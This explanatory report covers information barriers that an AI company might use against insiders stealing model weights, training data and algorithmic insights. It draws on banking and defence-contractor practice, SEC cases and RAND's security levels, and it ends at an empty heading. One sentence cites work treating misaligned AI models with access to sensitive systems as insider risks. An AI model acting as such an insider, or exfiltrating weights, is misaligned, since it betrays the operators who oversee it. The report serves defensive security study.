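# Information barriers against insiders who might take AI model weights and training data

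## What an information barrier is and what an AI company would use it to protect

An information barrier is a set of rules, access controls and checks that keeps information held by one group in an organisation from another group. Banks, law firms and accountants have long used these barriers to serve clients whose interests clash. Older names for them include Chinese wall, ethical screen and firewall. Companies that build the most capable AI systems would instead use one to guard against insider theft. Many employees and contractors work every day on the computers that hold these companies' most valuable secrets, and a foreign state, or a company under its direction, might recruit one of them or place someone among them.

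The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms in the UK. Its *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls* defines a wall as an arrangement that requires a person who holds information from one part of a business to withhold it from the clients of another part, or not to use it for them.

### The parts of a barrier

A working barrier has five parts. The first is a list of the protected information, specific enough for an employee to tell whether a given file is on it. The second is a list of the people on each side. The third is a means of keeping the two sides separate, such as locked floors, file permissions or separate networks. The fourth is a wall-crossing procedure for people outside the barrier who need the information. A named person applies, someone with authority approves, and the newcomer takes on the same duties of secrecy as everyone inside. The fifth is a record of who opened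 what and who approved which crossing, kept so that a person in neither group can audit it.

Law firms that follow the Queensland Law Society's *Appendix B* limit access to the electronic files on an earlier matter to "screened persons" and a compliance officer, and they run a continuing education programme for all personnel. English courts have also considered when a firm sets up its barrier. The accountancy firm KPMG did confidential work for Prince Jefri of Brunei and then took on an investigation of him for the Brunei Investment Agency. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against the firm. According to Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999), Lord Millett held that a barrier has to be an established part of a firm's structure, not one improvised for the occasion and defended with sworn statements from the staff doing the work. He looked for physically separate departments,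 strict procedures and monitoring by compliance officers. In March of that year another judge, Laddie (1999), attached a schedule headed "Information Barrier" to an order in a case against the accountants Robson Rhodes, which made the barrier's terms enforceable by a court.

### Honest colleagues and determined ones

Those barriers guard against conflicts of interest. The worry at KPMG was that decent accountants would use what they knew or reveal it by accident, not that they were spies. A conflict barrier keeps such people from temptation, and it can depend on their cooperation because they know the rule, mostly agree with it and could lose their careers by breaking it.

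A barrier against an adversary has to hold when an insider intends to cross it. That person will use the list of protected information to choose what to take, and will give an excellent reason when applying for a wall-crossing. Training sessions and signed undertakings do little to stop such a person, so the barrier has to rely on enforcement and on a record that the people whose actions it logs cannot access.

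At an earlier stage of the KPMG case, Mr Justice Pumfrey thought information barriers were well suited to "foreseeable or deliberate communication" but poorly suited to accidental or careless disclosure, according to Accountancy Age's *Online Extra*. He accepted that KPMG had taken all the steps one would expect, but still thought informal conversations were bound to occur. "Deliberate" here most naturally means one colleague openly passing a file to another, which a rule can forbid, rather than theft by stealth. But his remark also matters for protection against adversaries, because they can encourage careless disclosure. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, points out that a foreign intelligence service need not tell an employee who it is. It can pose as a customer with a demo product to try, or as a campaigner for a cause the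 employee already believes in, so an employee who helps it may still be loyal to the company.

### Three things worth taking

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run and alter the model without the developer's restrictions. RAND focuses on weights because they are the product of everything that went into training the model, including computing that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids all of that and needs only the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure fixed before training), which the weights may reveal.

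A model's weights are in practice one very large file, and their size makes them harder to steal. Most people who use a model at work never need to read the file, so a company can keep it on a server and limit how much data leaves that server. RAND suggests, as one option, a monthly output quota of 1 gigabyte for each approved researcher, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. To steal a 1-terabyte model, a researcher using the whole quota would need 1,000 months, or more than 80 years. Fifty researchers acting together would need 20 months.

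Those figures overstate the protection, since a thief might settle for compressed weights or for a quarter of them. RAND therefore advises assuming an effective size at least ten times smaller, which cuts the time to about eight years for a lone researcher and two months for fifty. The quota therefore works well against one person but poorly against a group or an intruder who controls many colleagues' accounts. RAND also offers a stricter limit, which keeps total output below 1 percent of the weights a year. Fifty such quotas would exceed that limit for a model of this size, because together they allow 60 percent.

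Training data is the text, images, code, human ratings and practice tasks from which a model learns. It can take up more space than the weights (a rumour that RAND repeats put GPT-4's at more than 10 terabytes), but its size protects it less because a thief doesn't need all of it. A few thousand tasks written by specialists would fit on a memory stick and be useful on their own. The people who write, rate and clean the data also have to see it in readable form, while few users of the weights need that kind of access. RAND also considers training data harder to secure because companies often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they never had exclusive control of it. Nobody needs to steal public data, so the company has to guard only the material it commissioned or selected, and outside contractors may hold copies of that material.

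An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to train or run. An insight can be as short as a sentence or as long as tens of thousands of lines of code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A cap on network traffic would not catch such a leak. The paper counts a new method for cleaning data as an insight, but not the data itself.

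Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, but only that model. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds later, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A well-equipped state laboratory might therefore reasonably prefer the insight to the weights.

### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes former staff, repair technicians and vendors. CISA distinguishes negligent insiders, who know the rules and ignore them, from accidental ones, who make mistakes such as mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. Intentional insiders act for gain or out of grievance. Some insiders collude with an outsider,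 and others are contractors who never formally joined the organisation.

For an AI company worried about foreign states, it also matters how the person came to help:

- A careless insider has no purpose at all, and good default settings on the company's systems do more than suspicion.
- A disgruntled insider often shows it. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report that in almost 40 percent of convicted cases of employees removing data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.
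- A recruited insider may have been entirely loyal when hired. RAND gives the example of two US Navy sailors whom the authorities arrested in 2023, accused of passing sensitive military information to China for bribes. A background check at the door cannot find a recruitment that lies years ahead.
- A coerced insider may hate what they are doing. Threats can reach family and friends, and a recruiter can manufacture a hold over somebody by coaxing them into one small breach and then threatening to report it.
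- A planted insider joins in order to take things. A state trains a strong candidate before the application goes in, and RAND notes that it need not do so for each target, because many employers select for similar qualities.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that AI models with access to sensitive government systems also count as insider risks, since the usual definitions are based on authorised access and harm and do not require malice. In September 2026, CISA published a revised insider threat guide with new material on AI and remote work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

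### Owners, states and passports

People discussing foreign insiders tend not to distinguish between working for a foreign-owned firm, taking direction from a foreign state, and holding a foreign passport.

Foreign ownership matters because an owner can influence a company through ordinary channels. Head office can ask for a file and a local employee can send it, with no spy involved. RAND describes a variant in which an investor gains leverage over an AI company and then promotes a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access. Many foreign-owned firms do nothing of the kind, and their employees may never deal with the owner.

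A state directs a person when someone acting for its government tells them what to obtain and they try to obtain it. This is conduct, and so is the evidence for it, such as concealed contacts, unexplained money, and requests for files that have nothing to do with their job.

A passport shows citizenship but none of that. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who spied for Moscow, was an American with authorised access to the secrets he sold. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade, was also American. Both would have passed a nationality test. Such a test would also raise many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company employs 1,000 foreign nationals and two of them work for a foreign state. A rule that treats a foreign passport as a warning sign would wrongly flag 998 people and still miss any agent with a domestic passport.

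A state can threaten someone's relatives who live within its reach, but citizenship is a poor measure of who is open to that pressure, and being open to it is not the same as acting on the state's instructions. A naturalised citizen may have parents in the country concerned, while a foreign national may have nobody there. Exiles who fled a government can be among its targets; RAND cites reports that China intimidates and coerces exiles around the world. When vetting staff, a company can ask everyone with access directly about their contacts, family and finances. US export law does depend on nationality, but it governs who may receive a technology and does not assess anyone's loyalty.

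### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How strong a barrier a company needs depends on which attackers it has to stop. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5, as a system likely to thwart that class. The definition of SL5 is more cautious, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the full definitions, and the table summarizes them.

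| Attacker class | Typical attackers | Upper size of one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers seizing an opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have far less money but real access | SL3 |
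| OC4 | Leading state groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state resources | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states on top priorities | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion, state resources | SL5 |

SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is meant to stop them. It bars even authorised users from reading the weights directly, except on an isolated network. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 may work on the isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and staff with access go through extensive screening every six months.

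SL3 is designed to stop an employee, perhaps a senior one, who has only an employee's means. A planted state operative is also an employee, but has an intelligence service's money, training, legal cover and stock of undisclosed software flaws. Under RAND's definitions, that makes the attack an OC4 operation, or OC5 if the state gives it high enough priority, so it exceeds what SL3 is designed to stop. The measures RAND adds at higher levels are consistent with this reading. SL4 adds reliability checks modelled on a US government programme, support from counterintelligence agencies where possible, occasional integrity tests and the vetting of investors. At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone, and people who handle sensitive material receive protection against threats and extortion.

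The scale is based on judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, security firms and AI companies, but nobody has tested the benchmarks against the attackers they are meant to stop. The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. Above SL3 they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach.

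The scale originated in that report, and work in 2026 added a parallel set of levels for algorithmic insights and a detailed standard for SL5. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts and concluded that AI companies face state threats that no company can handle alone. They want governments to share classified intelligence with the companies and help adapt personnel vetting for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Several of them disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, and those firms would benefit from the call for more auditing and testing. The case for government help with vetting depends less on that interest, since a company has no intelligence service of its own to identify applicants trained by another state.

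## How investment banks keep client secrets from their own traders

A company that plans to take over another usually hires an investment bank for advice. Its bankers learn which company the client wants, roughly when it will bid and how much it will pay. The same bank employs traders who buy and sell shares. Suppose the target's shares trade at $40 and the client will offer $55. A trader who hears of the plan and buys 100,000 shares makes about $1.5 million when the news comes out, at the expense of the people who sold. The client may lose too, since early buying pushes up the price of the company it wants. Lawyers call what the bankers know material nonpublic information, which means facts that the public doesn't have and that a reasonable investor would think important in deciding whether to trade.

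A country can avoid much of the problem by forbidding anyone to own both kinds of business. Israel, for example, bars holding companies from owning both a dealer and another kind of investment firm (Lee, Nathan and Wang, *China Walls*, 2024). The United States lets large financial groups own both and relies on information barriers between them.

### The duty in Section 15(g)

Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies to broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers and for themselves. It requires each firm to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written policies reasonably designed, given the nature of its business, to prevent the firm or its people from misusing material nonpublic information. Congress first enacted this requirement as Section 15(f), and the Dodd-Frank Act later renumbered it, according to Proskauer's *Information Barriers at Broker-Dealers* (2012).

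A firm can therefore break this law even if nobody trades on a secret, and even if it has an excellent manual, when its managers don't enforce it. The duty dates from 1988, although Lee and colleagues link the punishment of weak barriers to rules made after 2008.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, enforces the duty. Its staff study *Broker-Dealer Policies and Procedures Designed to Segment the Flow* (1990) describes a further incentive in the 1988 law. If an employee trades on inside information, the employer may have to pay up to three times the profit gained or the loss avoided. The SEC must first show that the employer knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it, or that it neglected the required procedures and so contributed substantially to the offence. A working barrier is therefore also a legal defence, which helps explain why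 banks spend money on barriers that make them forgo profitable trades.

The law doesn't specify how a barrier should be designed. SEC staff considered writing detailed rules in 1990 but decided against it because firms varied so much. They left routine inspection to the stock exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory bodies, under the SEC's oversight.

### Separate floors and secret lists

Banks call the departments that handle confidential deals the "private side" and the trading and sales departments the "public side". SEC staff visited 23 firms for the 1990 study. All of them kept their departments physically apart, restricted access to files, offices and computers, and used code names for sensitive projects. A minority also ran security checks on their phone lines. Lee and colleagues write that the two sides now typically have separate entrances and sit behind opaque, soundproof partitions.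 Computer scientists have formalized the same idea as the Brewer-Nash rule, under which a person who opens one client's files loses access to those of its competitors.

A bank that keeps its traders apart from the people who know a client's secret must still decide what the traders may do while it remains secret. If they suddenly stop trading a company's shares, other investors will guess that the bank has a secret about that company. Banks therefore keep two lists of securities.

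The watch list is confidential. Usually only the compliance or legal department, the head of investment banking and a few senior managers know what is on it. Traders mostly keep trading those shares as normal, unaware that compliance staff are checking their trades. The restricted list circulates widely and generally stops the bank from trading a share for itself, its employees from trading it, and its brokers from recommending it to customers. Most firms in the 1990 study used the restricted list only when a deal was about to become public, since by then adding a share to the list would reveal little.

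One large firm divided its watch list into three grades. A share got the lowest grade if the bankers thought their information would hardly move the market, or if a client had not yet settled on a target. Compliance then checked only the firm's research reports on that share. The middle grade barred the firm's arbitrage desk, which bets on takeovers, from trading the share. The top grade, for live mergers, restricted the firm's own trading and triggered reviews of employees' trades.

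The compliance team that maintains the lists, known as the control room, depends on bankers to report secrets promptly. In 1990 some firms added a client's shares only once the client had signed an engagement letter, and SEC staff objected that this often came well after the bank had learned the secret. At a few firms the investment bankers alone decided when to add shares, so compliance could not tell whether they habitually waited too long. The lawyer Pinedo reported in *Good Walls, Better Compliance* that examiners in 2012 still found firms that waited for an official mandate.

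### Crossing the wall

Bankers sometimes need help from the other side of the information barrier, such as an analyst's view of an industry. SEC staff found that bankers who asked without saying why routinely failed to hide the reason. An analyst who follows a company, has heard merger rumours about it and knows that it is a client of the bank will correctly guess why from almost any question.

Banks usually handle this with a wall-crossing, in which they openly tell the analyst the secret and monitor the analyst as a temporary member of the deal team. Staff thought the head of compliance should approve significant contact of this kind beforehand, because compliance can only monitor the trades of people it knows have the secret. At a number of firms, however, the bankers decided alone and told compliance afterwards. At others, compliance played no part, or heard about the crossing but kept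 no record.

People outside the bank can cross the wall too. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2024) describes the written rules that Morgan Stanley, a large American investment bank, had for this. Before revealing material information about a coming share sale, an employee had to ask an investor whether it wanted to be wall-crossed and warn it that the information was confidential. The employee could then disclose only what was reasonably necessary to gauge the investor's interest. Inside the bank, anyone who received material nonpublic information had to log it with the compliance department's control group.

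An analyst who has learned about a merger can't forget it, so it is hard to decide when to lift the restrictions on them. Some firms wait a set period, according to Pinedo. That works for information that stops being secret, as a takeover plan does on the day it is announced.

### Recordings and trade reviews

Banks monitor and record the communications of staff behind the barrier, and many also log those employees' contacts with outside investors. Recording covers only the channels the bank controls, so colleagues can avoid it by talking in person.

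Banks also monitor trades to catch employees who misuse client secrets. Nearly all the firms in the 1990 study made employees keep their personal trading accounts with the firm, and some required permission before each trade. Some imposed holding periods of 30 days to a year, which made it harder to profit quickly from a secret. When a share joined the watch list, compliance staff commonly reviewed the previous 5 to 30 business days of trading and then checked new trades the following day. At least three large New York firms also kept a "rumor list" of companies in recently announced or rumoured deals, including deals they had no part in, and looked for suspicious trades in the weeks before the news.

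In 1990, firms did not usually question an employee who traded a watch-list share unless a pattern emerged or the employee had an obvious link to a source of the secret. A few regional firms cancelled such trades without giving a reason. SEC staff thought the cancellations probably revealed to the employee what the firm was trying to hide.

Someone who knows about a takeover can also profit without trading the target's shares. The SEC (2012) reported that some firms had extended their reviews to credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default), equity swaps (contracts that pay according to a share's performance), loans and bond options.

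### What examiners found in 1987, 1990 and 2012

SEC staff examined the information barriers at six large New York firms in 1987. They had doubts about all six barriers and found record-keeping "inconsistent at best". By 1990 the big New York firms had improved, but some smaller firms had little more than a statement that information was confidential. Staff still wanted firms to dramatically improve how they documented what they did.

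The SEC issued its next broad review in September 2012. The law firm Shearman & Sterling (2012) called it the SEC's first comprehensive statement on these controls in more than two decades. The SEC examined six of the largest broker-dealers, while the New York Stock Exchange and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, examined another 13.

The examiners' main complaint was that people who held secrets had a significant amount of informal, undocumented contact with people in sales and trading who might profit from them. Proskauer explains that this matters because, without a record, nobody can trace a disclosure afterwards, whether accidental or deliberate. At some firms, executives "above the wall" received secrets from one department while running another that could trade on them, with few if any restrictions or checks. Some firms did not look at what traders did after a formal wall-crossing.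 Some had no controls for secrets that arrived by unusual routes, such as an employee's seat on the board of another company.

Examiners also found gaps in firms' procedures. Bankers sometimes promise confidentiality by email or in conversation, and no firm told examiners that it had a way to spot such promises if the banker didn't report them, according to Pinedo. Firms gave outside investors passwords to online data rooms but had no formal procedure for removing an investor who had dropped out, or for closing the room after the deal.

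The practices that examiners praised relied more on automation. Some firms logged which employees had opened confidential electronic files. Others checked key cards and network permissions against the list of people authorized to have them, or automatically notified the control room of new deals. Some designed separate trading reports for different kinds of confidential information, because a trader would exploit news of a merger differently from news of a bond issue.

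The review shows where controls were weak but not how often secrets leaked, and the published summaries mostly refer to "some" firms without giving numbers. Its complaint about undocumented contact closely resembles those of 1987 and 1990, although the SEC had brought significant cases and imposed substantial fines in the meantime. Banks seem to have become much better at recording who opens a file or makes a trade than at recording what colleagues tell each other. Financial Planning's *Broker-Dealers' Private Information Not Private Enough* reports that examiners said they would return to the informal areas.

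### Studies that found leaks

Economists can look for leaks without inspecting a bank by checking whether one department profits from what another knows. Lee and colleagues list nine earlier studies. Eight of them, including Chen and Martin (2011), found signs of breached barriers, and one found no such evidence between trading desks and investment bankers in the same group. None used data later than 2013.

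Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023) studied banks that both lend to companies and trade their shares. A lender sees accounts and forecasts that shareholders don't. They found that a bank's traders earned higher returns on a company's shares after the bank had lent to it than they did on other shares. The simplest explanation is that loan officers' knowledge reached the trading desk. But a bank may lend in industries it already understands, where its traders would do well anyway, and a comparison of returns has to rule this out before it is evidence of a leak.

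Kondor and Pintér (2022) found that investment funds made more money when dealers under the same owner did a larger share of their business with well-connected clients, who presumably know more. The dealers may have passed on what they learned from their clients' orders, or the dealers and funds may have had a common source of information.

### A test on the shekel market

Lee and colleagues designed a test to distinguish a leak from these other explanations. They used the Bank of Israel's record of about 20 million foreign-exchange trades in Israeli shekels, which includes the firms' names and covers nearly all such trades from January 2019 to March 2024. The financial groups in the data own both dealers, which quote prices to clients, and funds, which invest. An information barrier separates each dealer from the funds under the same owner, but no barrier separates those funds from one another.

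A firm that makes an exceptionally large trade has probably learned something valuable. If it tells another firm in its group, that firm should trade more than usual at about the same time. The economists picked out the days with very large trades and measured each firm's total buying and selling. They expressed the changes in standard deviations, a measure of how much volume ordinarily varies.

A rise would prove little by itself, because public news can make everybody trade. The economists dealt with this through a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at a comparison group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dealer makes a huge trade and the fund under the same owner goes from $10 million a day to $14 million. If funds with no tie to that dealer went from $10 million to $13 million, only the remaining $1 million could be a response to a leak. On the days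 of the large trades, the economists found these differences:

| Firms compared with unrelated ones | Barrier between them and the large trader? | Extra trading, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Funds under the same owner as a dealer that made a large trade | Yes | None detected |
| Dealers under the same owner as a fund that made a large trade | Yes | None detected |
| Funds that often trade with the dealer but have a different owner | No | 0.76 |
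| Dealers that often trade with the fund but have a different owner | No | 0.182 |
| Funds under the same owner as the fund, using different dealers | No | 1.80 |
| Funds under the same owner as the fund, with a dealer in common | No | 3.15 |

The affiliates behind a barrier behaved like unaffiliated firms. At the 95 percent confidence level, the test could rule out an average rise above 0.082 standard deviations among the dealers, but only a rise above 0.53 among the funds. The evidence against leaks from a dealer to a fund is therefore weaker.

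The comparison with unrelated firms is meant to rule out news and knock-on effects, which would affect those firms too. A shared source of information, such as a data supplier that serves the whole group, is harder to rule out because unrelated firms would not have it. Lee and colleagues reasoned that such a source would usually lead some affiliates to trade before the day of the large trade, but they found no divergence between affiliates and unrelated firms before that day.

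The test can detect leaks, which makes the null result more credible. It found a strong response among funds with trading ties to a dealer, and earlier research had already shown that dealers and their regular clients share information. The economists excluded any fund that traded with the dealer on the day of the large trade or afterwards, so the extra volume was not simply the other side of the dealer's own deal.

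Firms under one owner probably do want to share information, which gives a barrier something to stop, because the affiliates without a barrier showed the largest response. Sharing a dealer evidently adds a signal of its own, so the figure of 1.80 for funds with different dealers is a better measure of what the funds told each other.

Israel's ban on joint ownership also makes the data more trustworthy. Israeli regulators have no such barriers to enforce, so a foreign bank can report honestly to them without incriminating itself. The result held in crises and calm periods, for hedge funds and other funds, and for large and small firms.

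### Why the results differ, and what the shekel cannot show

Lee and colleagues suggest that timing explains part of the disagreement. Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber used data from 2012 to 2017, when regulators were still phasing in the Dodd-Frank Act, and most of the other studies looked at earlier years. If the barriers became tighter, both sets of results could be right.

The secrets also differ in how long they stay useful. A loan officer learns about a company's finances over months, and that knowledge can stay useful for a long time, while knowledge of a large currency order is worth little after a few trading days. The two studies also measure different things, one returns and the other trading volume. If a fund planned to sell $10 million of shekels but buys $10 million instead after a tip, it profits from the leak without changing its total volume. A study of returns could catch that,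 but a study of volume would miss it.

Occasional leaks could also occur without producing a detectable average response. If every leak caused a response of 1.80 standard deviations, as seen among funds under one owner with different dealers, the upper limit of 0.53 would still allow nearly three in ten of the dealers' large trades to leak. The limit for dealers, 0.082, is tighter but less reassuring than it looks, because even dealers with trading ties to a fund responded by only 0.182.

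Every group in the sample that has both a dealer and a fund does business in the United States, so the SEC could punish all of them. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the barriers from the effect of fear of the SEC. It also cannot show what happens to takeover secrets in the stock market. Finally, the study uses groups of funds to represent a dealer and a fund with no barrier between them. This comparison is imperfect because funds under one owner may have more reason to share information.

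The study suggests that large organisations can stop valuable information from flowing routinely between colleagues who would all gain from it, which is harder than keeping honest people from temptation. That is encouraging for a company worried about spies. But a bank that obeys the rule is cooperating with the regulator, as are most of its staff. The study also averages across millions of trades, so one agent passing on one secret would hardly change its result.

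### Virtu's shared passwords

Virtu Americas, a large American broker-dealer, traded for itself and also carried out orders for big institutional investors. The SEC (2023) sued it and its parent, Virtu Financial, alleging that the barrier between these businesses had a gap from about January 2018 to the beginning of April 2019. A database held details of customers' completed orders, including the customers' identities. According to the complaint, practically anyone at the firm and its affiliates, including the traders who dealt for Virtu itself, could open the database with two widely known sets of generic usernames and passwords. A trader who saw a large customer buying all day could guess that it would buy again the next day, and buy before it did.

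Virtu Financial (2023) replied that access had been only "hypothetical". It said it had found the problem itself while merging an acquired company's records, had tightened the controls and had told SEC examiners in 2019. The SEC had not alleged that anyone misused the data, and Virtu said that none of the more than 30,000 documents it had handed over contained any sign of misuse.

The shared passwords weaken that defence. The SEC alleged that the firm did not know which employees were using the database and so could not test for misuse, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2023). If ten people share one password, the log does not show which of them used the database, so a search of it will find little evidence of misuse whether or not anyone misused the data.

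In August 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, holding that the parties first needed to gather evidence on whether the safeguards were reasonable, according to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Virtu Financial Inc. et al*. The Section 15(g) duty was almost 36 years old by then, but lawyers for both sides agreed at the hearing that no earlier court decision settled what it requires, according to National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025).

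The SEC and Virtu settled before the court could decide. On December 2, 2025, the court entered a judgment that bars Virtu Americas from violating Section 15(g) and orders it to pay $2.5 million, according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). The firm neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the SEC dropped its other claims, including those that Virtu had misled customers about the barrier. The outcome confirms that a firm may have to pay for a weak barrier even when nobody has shown any misuse, but it doesn't establish how weak a barrier must be to violate the law.

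### Morgan Stanley's block trades

At Virtu the regulator complained of missing controls. Morgan Stanley had the controls on paper, and two senior employees ignored them.

The case concerned block trades, which are private sales of large amounts of a company's stock. The seller typically invites several banks to bid and insists on secrecy, because other investors who hear of the sale may sell first and drive the price down. The SEC (2024) found that from at least June 2018 to August 2021, Pawan Passi, who ran the Morgan Stanley desk handling these sales, and a subordinate told selected investors about sales before they happened. Those investors sold borrowed shares of the stock, expecting to replace them at a lower price. If Morgan Stanley won the block, it allocated them shares from it to replace the borrowed ones, which reduced the bank's risk of being left with stock that nobody wanted.

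Both men received yearly training on the confidentiality policy, and every employee had to certify compliance with the code of conduct each year. The invitations to bid also required secrecy, and one in March 2019 forbade even hypothetical conversations with possible buyers. These measures did not stop the two men, who profited by breaking the rules and whose jobs gave them the right to know the secrets.

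These leaks went directly from the bank to its clients, and a barrier between departments does little to stop that. But the SEC also found that Morgan Stanley had failed to enforce its internal barrier. Passi's desk shared information about some sales with a trading division on the public side. These conversations were not recorded, so the bank's list of who knew what was wrong. Trade surveillance starts from that list, so the bank could not properly check whether the division's trades drew on the confidential talks.

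Morgan Stanley agreed in January 2024 to pay more than $249 million, made up of about $138 million in profits, $28 million in interest and an $83 million penalty. Some of the money overlapped with payments under a parallel criminal settlement, in which the bank entered a non-prosecution agreement. Passi had to pay $250,000 and accept bars on working in the industry. In August 2025 the SEC approved a plan for distributing the money (*Order Approving Modified Plan of Distribution*, 2025).

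### What makes the barrier testable

A stolen takeover plan is worth money mainly to someone who trades on it, and trades leave records. To profit, Morgan Stanley's favoured investors had to short the right stock shortly before the sale. Passi's desk could keep its phone calls out of the logs, but it couldn't hide its clients' trades from the market's records. Outsiders can use such records too, and Lee and colleagues tested barriers at many banks at once without reading an email or entering a building. They could also check their method on firms that had no barrier.

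These traces can miss a leak, because a tip can travel through a friend's account or an obscure derivative, and a careful trader can keep purchases small enough to look ordinary. The wording of Section 15(g) helps by letting examiners act on shared passwords, late lists or missing logs without first finding a suspicious trade. A bank therefore can't rely on poor records to escape punishment. It is less clear how strongly this deters large firms, since $2.5 million is small compared with the profits a leak can bring.

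An AI company would not have the trading records that help expose leaks from a bank. An employee who copies model weights for a foreign laboratory need not buy or sell anything, and the laboratory can run the copy on its own computers, where no regulator collects a record of its use.

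## How US defence contractors keep secrets from foreign owners and foreign engineers

Stealing a radar design leaves no trail of share trades either, so the US government tries to settle who has power over a defence contractor before the contractor receives any secrets. Foreigners may own all or part of a contractor, but it can then do classified work only behind a barrier that the government has approved.

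Section 117.11 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the rules on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract, whether or not the foreign interest has ever used that power. This power usually comes from owning shares, but it can also come from a foreign loan or heavy dependence on foreign customers. In those cases, the remedy may be to end the loan or find other customers.

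For most contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, applies these rules. It considers how sensitive the information is, what security agreements the United States has with the owner's country, and any record of spying on American targets. It might therefore accept a shareholding by a British owner that it would reject from a Chinese one.

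### Five ways to limit an owner

The regulation offers five main instruments, listed here from the one that takes least power from the owner to the one that takes most.

| Instrument | Owner's position | What the owner keeps | Who guards the secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to choose a director | Its shares and votes | The existing board, which certifies every year that the owner has no access |
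| Security control agreement | A right to a board seat, but no control | Its votes and a voice on the board | At least one outside director and a government security committee |
| Special security agreement | Effective ownership or control | A minority of board seats and a direct voice in the business | Outside directors and a government security committee |
| Proxy agreement | Effective ownership or control | Title to the shares, the profits and perhaps a veto over a sale or merger | Proxy holders, who cast the owner's votes |
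| Voting trust | Effective ownership or control | The profits and perhaps the same veto | Trustees, who hold legal title to the shares |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British shareholder with 10 percent of the votes, too few to elect a director. In that case, a board resolution may be enough to mitigate the foreign ownership.

A foreign owner that controls a contractor has to weigh its say in the business against the contractor's access to secrets. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps a say, but the company generally needs a separate government finding, called a national interest determination, before it can handle the most sensitive material, including top secret information, nuclear weapons data and the keys to secure communications. A proxy agreement or voting trust removes this restriction but leaves the owner with little role beyond collecting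 the profits. The company must also have the money and organisation to operate independently of its owner.

### A special security agreement, step by step

Suppose a European engineering group wants to buy an American company that makes radar parts for the US Air Force. When negotiations begin, the American company has to tell DCSA who the buyer is and propose a way to limit the buyer's influence.

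The new board might have two directors from the parent, three outside directors and the company's American chief executive. The outside directors must outnumber the parent's, according to 2023 slides from the defence industry association NDIA. Outside directors must be US citizens who live in the country, hold the right clearance and have no previous connection with either company. DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* says they are expected to attend quarterly meetings.

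The outside directors and the chief executive, all of whom have clearances, form the government security committee. The parent's two directors can't join it unless DCSA agrees. The company's security officer works under the committee's authority, and managers can't appoint or replace that officer without the chairman's consent. Otherwise the parent could press managers to remove an officer who kept refusing its requests.

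The company also has an electronic communications plan, which includes a diagram showing which networks it shares with its parent and which it closes to the parent. The plan covers firewalls, email servers and remote administration. Remote administration deserves particular attention because an administrator at head office can often read a subsidiary's files without asking anyone.

A technology control plan covers foreign employees and visitors, with measures such as badges, escorts and separate work areas. Companies under these agreements generally also approve visits by the parent's staff in advance and record them. An engineer from the parent can then visit to discuss a civilian product without entering the radar laboratory.

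The parent will probably want to run payroll, personnel and computer support for the whole group because this is cheaper. The contractor has to list these services in an affiliated operations plan, including any that either business provides through an outside supplier, and DCSA has to approve the plan. The two businesses generally can't share an address.

Every year the committee's chairman sends DCSA a compliance report, which has to describe each breach, accidental or intentional, and what the company did about it. DCSA also meets the committee at least once a year to discuss whether the controls work and whether they need changing.

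These measures work best against an owner who asks for a file, because the employee then has a rule to cite and an officer to consult. But an employee in the radar laboratory who has been recruited to spy doesn't need the parent's board seats or network to take secrets. The company relies on individual clearances, need-to-know and its insider threat programme to guard against that person.

### What DCSA can see

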